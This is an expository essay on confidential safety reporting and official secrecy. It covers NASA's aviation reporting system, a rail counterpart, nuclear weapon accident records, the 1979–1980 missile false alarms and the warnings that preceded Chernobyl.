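On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the details to pilots at other airlines.

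United said it had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, that its crews found the clearance wording confusing. According to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the FAA responded that it did not know what to do with the information.

The FAA started a programme in 1975 to collect reports itself, but according to AOPA, the agency received none in six months. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, and the main pilots' union told the agency that someone else had to receive the reports. The FAA turned to NASA, which had researchers working on human error and no power over pilots. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976, and it soon averaged about 400 reports a month.

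This is about the closest thing to an experiment on whether it matters who receives the reports. The same workforce that had ignored the FAA's programme was soon reporting to NASA. But the comparison is rough, because James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, also insisted on stronger immunity for reporters, and the effects of immunity and a neutral recipient are hard to separate. The FAA had also signed its first agreement with NASA by August 1975, less than four months after launching its own programme, so some people may have waited for NASA's.

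Anyone may report to ASRS, including controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. If a report describes a hazard that needs attention, they send a de-identified alert to an organisation that can act on it. They combine reports of the same event and choose some for fuller analysis. Once they have de-identified an account, using "Airport ZZZ" as the standard substitute for a real airport's name, they enter it in a public database and destroy the original.

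The reporter's name and contact details are on a detachable strip. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and normally keeps no copy. If the FAA later learns of a violation from another source, the pilot can use the strip to prove they reported it.

That proof can spare the pilot a penalty. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

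- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The FAA has also promised not to seek reports from NASA or use them for enforcement, unless they concern crimes or accidents. NASA leaves the names on those reports. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines.

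According to AOPA, about 42 percent of reports have nothing to do with rule-breaking, so immunity does not explain every report. NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026 and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. NASA says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

### What becomes of the reports

Analysts had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, roughly one for every 280 reports. ASRS cannot order anyone to respond, but some recipients do. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint, enlarge and move a marking that warned crews off a closed area. In another case, pilots complained that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them. The FAA had approved the installation. ASRS issued an alert, the information reached the state's energy commission, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors.

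NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to wider changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. NASA admits that nobody can count the accidents the reports have prevented.

According to AOPA, experts select about 7 percent of reports for the public online database. NASA also reprints instructive extracts in its monthly newsletter, *Callback*. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the agency does not verify or validate the reports, so they can show how an error happened from the crew's point of view but are not investigated findings.

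The reports also cannot show how often an error happens. Pilots for airlines and air taxis wrote 53 percent of the reports received in February 2026, and controllers wrote 3 percent. If reports of runway errors double, crews may be making more errors or may have become more willing to report them.

### The railways' version

NASA runs a similar system for railways, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), with the Federal Railroad Administration. NASA is again the neutral recipient of reports and removes names using the same methods. But only 23 of about 800 US railroads had joined by 2022, and Wei and Heim report that some left because they thought it was ineffective.

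A count of companies is a crude measure because railroads vary enormously in size. Still, the difference from aviation is large, and it probably has much to do with who can punish the people who report. The FAA could offer pilots immunity from its own penalties without asking each airline. Railroad workers also have to fear discipline from their employers, so C3RS requires each railroad to sign an agreement limiting its right to discipline people who report. Norfolk Southern, one of the largest freight railroads, began a limited trial only in 2024, the year after one of its trains derailed and released toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio.

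A trusted recipient is therefore not enough. The example of INPO suggests that the recipient does not always have to be neutral either, since the companies that fund INPO also supply its information. They trust it because they control it and share an interest in preventing accidents. Reporters need to believe that the recipient will not cause harm, and it can earn that belief in different ways.

Reporting can be mandatory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving AI agents, points to European aviation law. EU Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with de-identification and non-punitive treatment of the person who reports. It shows that a legislature can require reports and protect the people who make them in the same law, but not how candid those reports will be.

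### NASA's withheld pilot survey

NASA tried to measure how often things went wrong through the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a telephone survey of pilots with roughly 24,000 interviews over about four years in the early 2000s. Interviewers asked how many times pilots had recently experienced events such as bird strikes or near collisions. Because the researchers chose whom to call, they could estimate rates, which they could not do from ASRS reports.

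NASA did not publish the survey's results, and in 2007 it refused a request for them from the Associated Press, partly on the grounds that the data could damage public confidence in the airlines and the airlines' commercial welfare. The Associated Press then reported that the survey had found some kinds of event at least twice as often as other government monitoring did. After protests in Congress, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, disowned the commercial reasoning, and the agency released an edited version of the data on 31 December 2007.

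NASA had good reason to remove details that might identify a pilot, but pilots didn't need the overall rate of bird strikes kept secret. The airlines might have preferred that secrecy, and NASA's first explanation put their interests ahead of the public's. The agency was neutral in a dispute between a pilot and the FAA, but it was less neutral when the results might embarrass the industry. A confidential system therefore needs a rule, set in advance, about what the recipient must publish after removing the names.

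### Who checks the insiders

Insiders may also fail to use the information they have. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter's route passed close beneath the approach to one of the runways.

The FAA already had data showing the danger. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Jennifer Homendy (2026) told Congress that the accident board had counted 4,067 encounters from January 2018 to February 2025 in which aeroplanes and helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other, including 348 within 500 feet. FAA rules required an annual review of the helicopter routes, but the agency could produce no record of one. A retired air traffic specialist working there as a contractor had also raised concerns about the routes with the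 tower's manager.

NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review the available data among the probable causes and the lack of effective data sharing with aircraft operators as a contributing factor. People inside the FAA may also have withheld reports. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an account of the board's hearing, describes testimony that staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad."

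Fifty years of confidential reporting to NASA had not prevented the collision. The board's findings concern how the FAA and the Army used information, so the collision is not evidence that ASRS failed. But it does show that collecting reports in confidence achieves little if the organisation with the power to act ignores the pattern and nobody outside can see it. After the accident, the FAA analysed helicopter routes at other airports around the country but left this one out. In January 2026 it told the NTSB that it had now studied this airport too, but it had not given the board the analysis by the time the board finished its report.

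The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where such encounters happen. It also asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit the FAA's data sharing and publish the results. The concern that publicity discourages candid reporting is little reason to resist the database, because radar records where aircraft are whether or not anyone files a report. The FAA could publish the number of near misses that instruments can detect and still protect the crews who explain what happened.

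## The case for official secrecy in nuclear weapons and missile warning

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both kept records of damaged bombs, fires near warheads and false warnings of attack, and neither wanted the other to read them. Under official secrecy, the state usually classifies such records and shows them only to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for a particular job. Secrecy can therefore keep the records from a weapon's own designers as well as from the enemy and the public.

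### What an enemy could do with the record

A nuclear arsenal has a permanent opponent whose spies, engineers and war planners would study any published weakness. A safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, found that a crew member who knew the system could send a missile into powered flight by tampering with metal shields around the launch circuits. The Navy had to change equipment and procedures across the fleet, which cost millions of dollars. Publishing the finding before those changes were finished would have given instructions to any sailor who wanted to launch a missile.

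The Polaris case comes from a history by William Stevens, published and summarised by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtains declassified documents. Stevens was the first head of nuclear safety at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons. He spent much of his career pressing officials to admit to hazards. Yet he feared that a potential wrongdoer could learn too much about how the weapons worked from military manuals, and he recommended removing unnecessary detail and giving the manuals to fewer people.

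Disclosing failures in missile warning systems could also help an enemy. After false alarms in June 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee. In their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they asked whether controllers could have dealt with a real attack if someone had first fed stray data into the system. An enemy who knew exactly how controllers had reacted to false data would be better able to imitate that data. A typical upgrade to the warning system took five to seven years, so a published flaw might have gone unfixed for that long.

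Secrecy also protects deterrence. The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* explains that a threat to retaliate works only if the adversary believes that enough weapons, and the means of commanding them, will survive an attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought neither superpower could count on their survival. In *Mad Fiction*, Blair (2014) writes that a small number of warheads could have killed or cut off either side's leaders, and that both governments closely guarded this fact. A rival who read the evidence might have decided that a first strike could succeed.

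These arguments are strongest for faults that nobody has yet corrected. They are weaker for old accidents, especially when the weapons have left service, and they do not justify secrecy to avoid embarrassment. One official study, described by the National Security Archive, warned that an accidental nuclear explosion could bring "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". If voters want fewer armed bombers in the air because bombers crash, they are using the record to hold the government accountable, which can happen without an enemy being involved.

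The United States and the Soviet Union had reasons to share some failures even with each other. In a 1971 agreement, they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and of any unidentified objects detected by their warning systems that could create such a risk.

### Sagan and the high-reliability theorists

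In *Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to examine how well the US military had learned from its nuclear mishaps. He found many close calls that earlier accounts had missed. A conference summary of his argument, also titled *Limits of safety* (1995), gives three conditions that limit safety in organisations that manage nuclear weapons.

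Sagan took the ideas of complexity and tight coupling from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that systems with both features will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Complexity means that the parts of the system interact in ways that nobody planned, so an extra safety device may create a hidden way for several devices to fail together. Tight coupling means that one failure quickly causes others and leaves little time to intervene.

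The remaining condition, parochial interests, matters most for failure records. Military units want to protect their budgets, reputations and readiness to fight, and they often write the accounts of their own accidents. They may blame a junior operator, or they may leave an awkward event out of the official history, which prevents their successors from learning from it.

An accident near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980 shows how blame can shift to subordinates. A mechanic dropped a socket into a Titan II missile silo, and it pierced the missile's fuel tank. The missile later exploded, killing an airman, David Livingston, and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. In *On the Brink*, a review for The American Scholar, Sagan recounts that the Air Force said nobody had ordered Livingston to switch on the fan whose spark set off the explosion. The colleague who had gone in with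 him strongly disputed this.

Sagan's opponents were high-reliability theorists, chiefly Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley. They had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, redundant equipment and checks, constant training, and a culture in which junior staff could act on a hazard and everyone studied mistakes.

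In *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), La Porte replied that Sagan had overstated the claims of La Porte's group, which had described what some unusually reliable organisations did but had not promised that others could avoid accidents by copying them. High-reliability theorists can also point out that no US weapon has ever had an accidental nuclear detonation, even a partial one. Sagan himself credits Damascus and other accidents with leading to solid missile fuel, explosives that are harder to set off, and devices that keep stray electricity from a warhead's detonators.

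The military did learn from some accidents. But the clean record cannot settle the dispute, because either skill or luck would produce it. A better test is whether people inside the system learned from events that outsiders knew about only in part or not at all.

### The crash at Thule

On 21 January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

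Thule also housed a radar that watched for Soviet missiles, and the bomber's job was to monitor it. If the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bomber force, lost contact with Thule, the crew could report whether the base had been attacked or a line had merely failed. The arrangement had already proved useful on 24 November 1961, when, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, SAC lost contact with both Thule and the main warning headquarters in Colorado. SAC ordered its entire alert force to prepare for takeoff, then called off the alert when a bomber circling over Thule made contact with the radar station. The failure of a single telephone switch had cut both connections, because AT&T had not supplied the separate backup circuits it had promised.

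Sagan saw that the extra safeguard could itself produce a false warning. If the burning aircraft had hit the radar station, SAC would have lost the radar and the bomber together. If a bomb had also exploded, the sensors would have reported a nuclear blast. This would have looked very much like the start of a Soviet attack to commanders in the US.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the radar link goes silent on one day in 100 and the bomber on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both go silent on the same day about once in 100,000 days. But if one in ten losses of the bomber also destroys the link, this happens about once in 9,200 days, nearly eleven times as often.

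The United States ended armed airborne alert flights the day after the Thule crash. The Pentagon later cited the accidents, the cost, and the arrival of missiles that made the flights less necessary. Its public account of Thule covers the crash, the fire and the clean-up of contaminated ice, but omits the bomber's mission. Readers could therefore learn that armed flights might spread plutonium, but not that the crash of a plane guarding a warning system might look like the attack it was there to detect.

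### Counting the accidents

The Damascus explosion led the Pentagon to compile a public list of nuclear weapon accidents, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons* describes 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. The Air Force had already released 26 of the summaries in 1977.

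While researching his book *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a much longer record, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967), a classified document of 225 pages. He told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it covered about 1,000 accidents and incidents in less than ten years (Drollette, 2023, *Interview with Eric Schlosser*). Of the Pentagon's 32 accidents, 21 happened in the same period.

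A figure of at least 1,200 often appears beside these, but it counts weapons and comes from a different document. Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013) traces it to a 1970 report that Sandia ordered. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) gives a similar total of 1,250 weapons in at least 700 significant events. Blair's review mistakenly attributes the 1,200 weapons and the 32 accidents to one document.

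| Record | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense list | 1950–1980 | 32 accidents |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency list | July 1957–March 1967 | About 1,000 accidents and incidents |
| Report ordered by Sandia, in Nextgov | 1950–March 1968 | At least 1,200 weapons in significant accidents and incidents |

Most of the gap comes from the definition of an accident. The Pentagon counted an event as an accident only if it involved a launch or use that could risk war, a nuclear detonation, the explosion or burning of a weapon or radioactive component, radioactive contamination, the loss or theft of a weapon, or a public hazard. When a warhead fell about eight feet from a Navy missile in Florida in 1966 and was only dented, the researchers called it a "significant incident" and left it out.

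The 1967 list includes much smaller events. In one, a crane dropped a training bomb three feet without visible damage. In another, a crew unloaded a training bomb without disconnecting its arming wires from the aircraft. The wires pulled out, the firing sequence ran and the detonator wires fired. The bomb was inert, but different sources had reported very similar accidents three times. A safety engineer would want to know about these, even though none was close to a nuclear explosion.

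Schlosser considers the official total arbitrary. By his count, 16 of the 32 accidents could not have caused a nuclear detonation, in some cases because the weapon contained no nuclear material. Yet the list omits a fire at Lakenheath, a US air base in England, in January 1961. A fighter's fuel tanks fell onto the runway and ignited, and flames engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the plane. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's high explosives could detonate. Schlosser says the US and British governments both denied the fire had happened.

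The public entries can also mislead by omission. In October 1959, a B-52 with two nuclear weapons collided with a refuelling tanker over Kentucky. According to the Pentagon's list, searchers recovered both weapons intact, one partly burned. The classified entry that matches this collision reports no burning but describes extreme internal damage.

The entry for Goldsboro, North Carolina, where a B-52 broke apart in January 1961, records that one bomb came down by parachute with little damage. It does not mention that the bomb had gone through most of its arming sequence on the way down. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, wrote in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The public did not see his memo until 2013.

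### What weapon designers could see

The 1967 list was meant for commanders and others with nuclear weapons responsibilities, and its publishers planned to update it every quarter. But Bob Peurifoy and Stevens, whom Schlosser calls Sandia's two leading safety engineers of the Cold War, had never seen it until Schlosser showed it to them decades later. Many of the events were new to them, and reading about them upset both engineers. On Democracy Now!, Schlosser concluded that the Air Force was not telling weapon designers about problems in the field.

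Weapon designers could see part of the accident record. In *Command and Control*, Schlosser describes Stevens reading accident reports at the Defense Atomic Support Agency after taking charge of Sandia's new safety department in 1968. But Stevens had worked on weapon safety for years before he read them.

What he read changed his view of the risk. Fires had directly exposed 23 weapons without detonating any of them. Even if the chance of detonation were 12 percent each time, none of the 23 would detonate about 5 percent of the time. Since March 1968, the Pentagon had required that the chance of detonation in an accident be no more than one in a million, and 23 cases were too few to show that the weapons met that standard.

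Sandia's engineers responded by burning and crushing components. They found that a charred circuit board could conduct electricity, and that melted solder could flow back and reconnect a circuit it was supposed to break. These findings helped lead to safer designs. This is good evidence that people can learn from secret records when the records reach someone with the skill and authority to investigate.

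Getting the armed services to act was harder. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed modification or retirement. Stevens recalled that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with "mostly delaying actions". There was a long dispute over the W69, a warhead on short-range missiles carried by B-52s. Officials avoided questions about it until 1989 and 1990, when Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress and the Washington Post published the story. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney then banned loading these missiles on alert bombers in peacetime.

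The W69 case is the clearest sign that secrecy delayed a correction. Engineers had reported the hazard internally, but the officials who could remove it would have had to accept fewer weapons on alert. Publicity gave them another reason to act.

Stevens later wrote his history to pass on such lessons to nuclear weapons specialists across the government, but Sandia classified it higher than he had intended. He prepared a shorter version, and the Department of Energy raised its classification too.

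### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and part of the simulation had reached the live warning displays. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard. Satellites and radars showed no missiles, and within minutes officers judged the warning false.

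The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) shows how partial publicity made matters worse. News of the false warning leaked within two days, and the New York Times reported, citing sources, that nobody had thought the warning urgent enough to inform top officials. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev then wrote privately to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and he was particularly alarmed by the reports that American leaders had not been told. The US replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, privately thought the Soviets had reason to worry, because false alerts were "not a rare occurrence".

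The State Department meanwhile briefed NATO allies, partly to prevent Moscow from using the incident to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons. The alliance was then debating whether to accept new US missiles in Europe. The department's concern supports the argument that a published failure can help an opponent. But the department gave the allies a wrong reason for the fighters' takeoff.

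A precursor to the next false alarms came on 28 May 1980, when displays at SAC showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds and displays at an alternate command post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody convened a conference. Until then, NORAD had kept no record of false messages that its own equipment generated, although it thought they occurred two or three times a year. Even people with every clearance therefore could not look for a pattern in them.

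At about 2:25 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified papers to reconstruct what happened next. Two minutes later, SAC ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD said it had detected nothing, but at 2:31 SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's command centre saw 200 submarine missiles. The duty officer there convened the four command posts, and ten minutes later called a more senior threat assessment conference. As a result, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, although NORAD had already judged the data false. The conference ended at 2:57.

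The date of one of the best-known stories about these alarms is uncertain. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recalled that a telephone call woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 2,200 missiles. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, while the 2023 reconstruction links it to 3 June. The hour of the call and the repeated twos in the missile count fit June better.

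The twos came from a faulty chip. NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip, which cost 46 cents, replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, and NORAD could not see what it was sending. When NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration on 6 June to reproduce the fault, the false data returned and SAC started its bombers' engines again. Later tests failed to make the chip malfunction, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown told a surprised Carter in July.

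Reporters had the story by 6 June, and on 20 June the Senate committee's chairman asked Hart and Goldwater to investigate. They produced a classified report and a public one. The public one gives the cause, the number of earlier conferences and the main corrections, so secrecy did not prevent a useful account. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because trained people had recognised the data as false. High-reliability theorists could cite this as a case of human checks working.

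GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), its fourth report on the system since 1978, was less reassuring and judged that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. According to the 2023 reconstruction, it is also hard to explain why officers escalated the alarm on 3 June if everyone was convinced the data were wrong. On 6 June, SAC kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference had ended.

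In response, NORAD changed the test message to remove missile numbers, added checks for transmission errors and installed a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft. NORAD also got a test facility separate from the live system. It had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm but had not received the money. Officials then took less than two months to complete approvals that normally took 12 to 18.

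The alarms would have frightened officials even without publicity, so publicity may not explain the speed of the fixes. The improvements were also limited. In 1985 testimony, GAO put the cost of the fixes at more than $16 million and found the general state of the warning system similar to four years earlier.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The system appeared to be working properly, and procedures called for the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, he could not yet be sure the alarm was false, but he reported it as false, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. Investigators later found that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

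The Soviet government kept the incident secret, as it did with faults in its reactors, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. There was no press leak, public parliamentary inquiry or independent audit. Secrecy did not prevent the military from investigating and finding the cause, but outsiders could not check whether it had corrected the system or only explained the event. Petrov later said his superiors had reprimanded him for not filling in the logbook during the alarm.

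### Two investigations of one accident

The US armed forces also use a narrower form of secrecy that protects witnesses. After a serious aircraft accident, the Air Force normally conducts two investigations. One is run by a safety board, which works quickly to prevent another accident. The board can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline or sue them, and the Air Force withholds those statements and the board's deliberations from the public. This protection is called safety privilege.

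An accident investigation board then prepares a report for relatives, courts and the public. The safety board gives it factual material such as wreckage analysis and flight recordings, but it must interview the witnesses again without promising confidentiality. A pilot can therefore admit a mistake to the safety board, and the public still gets an account of the crash.

The courts have accepted this arrangement. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the D.C. Circuit denied a bomber crash survivor, who was suing the propeller's manufacturer, access to confidential testimony about the crash, but allowed the release of mechanics' factual findings. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that people could not use the Freedom of Information Act to get such confidential statements. As in the lawsuit over the nuclear industry's confidential reports, the judges relied on officials'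 assurances that witnesses would be less candid without confidentiality.

Safety privilege suits a system that must learn from human error, because the privilege withholds testimony but leaves the accident on the public record. For nuclear weapons, the state may withhold both. In May 2014, three airmen damaged a Minuteman III missile while working on it in its silo. The Associated Press reported in January 2016 that the Air Force had classified the accident board's report and would release only a summary.

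### Inspection results since 2017

In 2003, half of the US Air Force units responsible for nuclear weapons failed their safety and security inspections despite advance warning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Four years later, an Air Force crew in North Dakota unknowingly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. For 36 hours, nobody in the Air Force noticed they were missing.

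The Pentagon had long withheld the details of nuclear inspections but let the public know whether a unit had passed. In July 2017, the Associated Press reported that the Pentagon had begun withholding the overall grade as well, so that adversaries would not learn about weaknesses. An enemy might want to know which base had just failed. Waiting a year and then publishing only the total number of failures across the force would reveal much less, while still letting the public see a decline like the one in 2003.

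Britain's Ministry of Defence likewise stopped releasing its internal nuclear safety regulator's annual reports in 2017, citing national security, after publishing them for about a decade. The published reports had repeatedly warned of a shortage of qualified nuclear engineers.

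## Why warnings failed to prevent later reactor accidents

Blandford and May point out that all three major accidents at nuclear power plants had precursors, often at another plant or in another country. Wider publication might have prevented a disaster where secrecy kept those warnings from the people who needed them, but it would have achieved less where people had the warnings and did nothing. The histories of Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and several Japanese reactors include both kinds of failure.

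### The flaw in Chernobyl's emergency rods

Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water cools the fuel and graphite slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The water also absorbs some neutrons, but steam absorbs fewer. Because the graphite still slows neutrons when the water turns to steam, boiling can speed up the reaction, which then boils more water.

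Engineers measure reactivity, the push toward a faster chain reaction, in units of β, the small fraction of neutrons released with a delay after atoms split. Below one β, the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to grow, so people and machines have time to respond, but above one β, power can multiply within a second. The RBMK's designers calculated that a core losing its water would gain up to 2β of reactivity and then shut itself down. Tests that began at Leningrad in 1973 indicated a gain of about 5β once the fuel had aged, with no shutdown. A Soviet regulatory commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg found that designers, operators and the regulator had all failed to give the discrepancy proper weight. Its 1991 report is an annex to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) revised its account of the disaster.

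The control rods had a separate flaw. Most had an absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it. When an operator raised a rod all the way, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Fully inserting the rod took 18 seconds, and as it came down, the graphite pushed that water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction sped up at the bottom of the core before the absorber got there.

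How much this mattered depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. Operators expressed this as the operating reactivity margin, which converts the absorbing power of all the inserted rods into an equivalent number of standard rods. Calculations after the accident showed how the margin changed the effect of an emergency shutdown:

| Margin, in equivalent rods | Effect of inserting all the rods |
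|---|---|
| About 30 | A strong slowing of the reaction |
| About 15 | A slowing of less than one β in the first six seconds |
| 7 | A speeding up during the first eight seconds |

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps while it ran down. After an unplanned fall in power, they withdrew more control rods to bring the reactor up to 200 megawatts, well below the 700 they had intended. The reactivity margin was then equivalent to about 8 rods. At 1:23:40 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons nobody has established. According to the commission's preferred calculations, power rose several tens of times in about five seconds. INSAG thought that inserting the rods had probably been decisive, but warned that nobody may ever know for certain what destroyed the reactor.

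### What the weapons ministry hid after Leningrad

Ten years earlier, on 30 November 1975, operators at Leningrad Unit 1, the first RBMK-1000, had run into similar difficulties. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the night mainly from memoirs and later comments by an engineer who was on the shift.

A turbine operator disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, then built up in the core. To restart the reactor despite the xenon, the crew withdrew almost all the control rods. Only one region of the core came back to power, and the crew increased its output too quickly. A fuel channel burst, and the plant later had to remove nearly 100 leaking fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactive release range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies.

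The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that ran the nuclear weapons programme, while Chernobyl belonged to the Energy Ministry. The weapons ministry investigated the Leningrad accident itself and did not let Energy Ministry staff take part or read the file. The day after the accident, Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, came to the Leningrad control room and asked about it. He could not read the shift log because the plant's director had forbidden staff to share such information with Energy Ministry employees.

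Shteynberg's commission was not convinced by the official explanation, a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel. In 1976 a panel at the same ministry had called for more work on the steam effect, and the Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific manager, had wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. Neither request makes much sense if the only problem was a defective channel. The original inquiry's findings are still unpublished, so historians cannot check how much its members understood.

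Designers did apply part of the lesson. According to Yusov and colleagues, they added control rods and automatic regulators for separate regions of the core, and introduced a rule that operators must shut the reactor down if the margin fell below 15 rods. Chernobyl received the rule, but its staff, like those at other plants, thought it was meant to keep power evenly distributed through the core, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

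In 1975 the designers may also have thought the limit on the margin was about keeping power evenly spread. But by 1980 one of their institutes had found that a lower margin made the steam effect stronger, and nobody explained this to the operators. On 25 April 1986, the day before the accident, Chernobyl's crew ran the reactor below the limit for more than six hours. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. A crew would probably be more willing to tolerate this if they thought the limit was about power distribution and did not know that the emergency button might fail.

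### The rod tests of 1983

In late 1983, engineers starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania found that control rods entering from the top could briefly speed up the reaction. They found the same effect that winter at Chernobyl Unit 4, which later exploded. The commissions overseeing the tests proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many an operator could fully withdraw. The Kurchatov Institute called the effect extremely dangerous and expected further analysis to reveal more hazards.

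This warning went to every plant with an RBMK, unlike the findings from Leningrad. In 1984 the chief design organisation wrote that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 (Unit 4 had 211) and to require the others to stay at least half a metre inside the core. It never imposed the limit, and nobody redesigned the rods. INSAG attributed this to a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

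Nobody had warned the operators that their shutdown system could increase the reactor's power. Plant managements had been told to expect a new rule, but it was never issued, and nobody had changed the operating procedures. The rule might not have been enough anyway, since Shteynberg's commission calculated that it would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods. The commission thought the full set of proposals from the tests, including new rods, might have prevented the accident.

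Other warnings went to people who could not have fixed the rods. In a secret note of May 1983, *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, the KGB officer Samoilov (1983) identified Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl as the country's most dangerous nuclear plants. He worried that the reactors had no protective shell and that the older units had no emergency core flooding. He did not mention the rods, which engineers did not test at Ignalina until that winter. The government also classified information about a September 1982 accident at Chernobyl.

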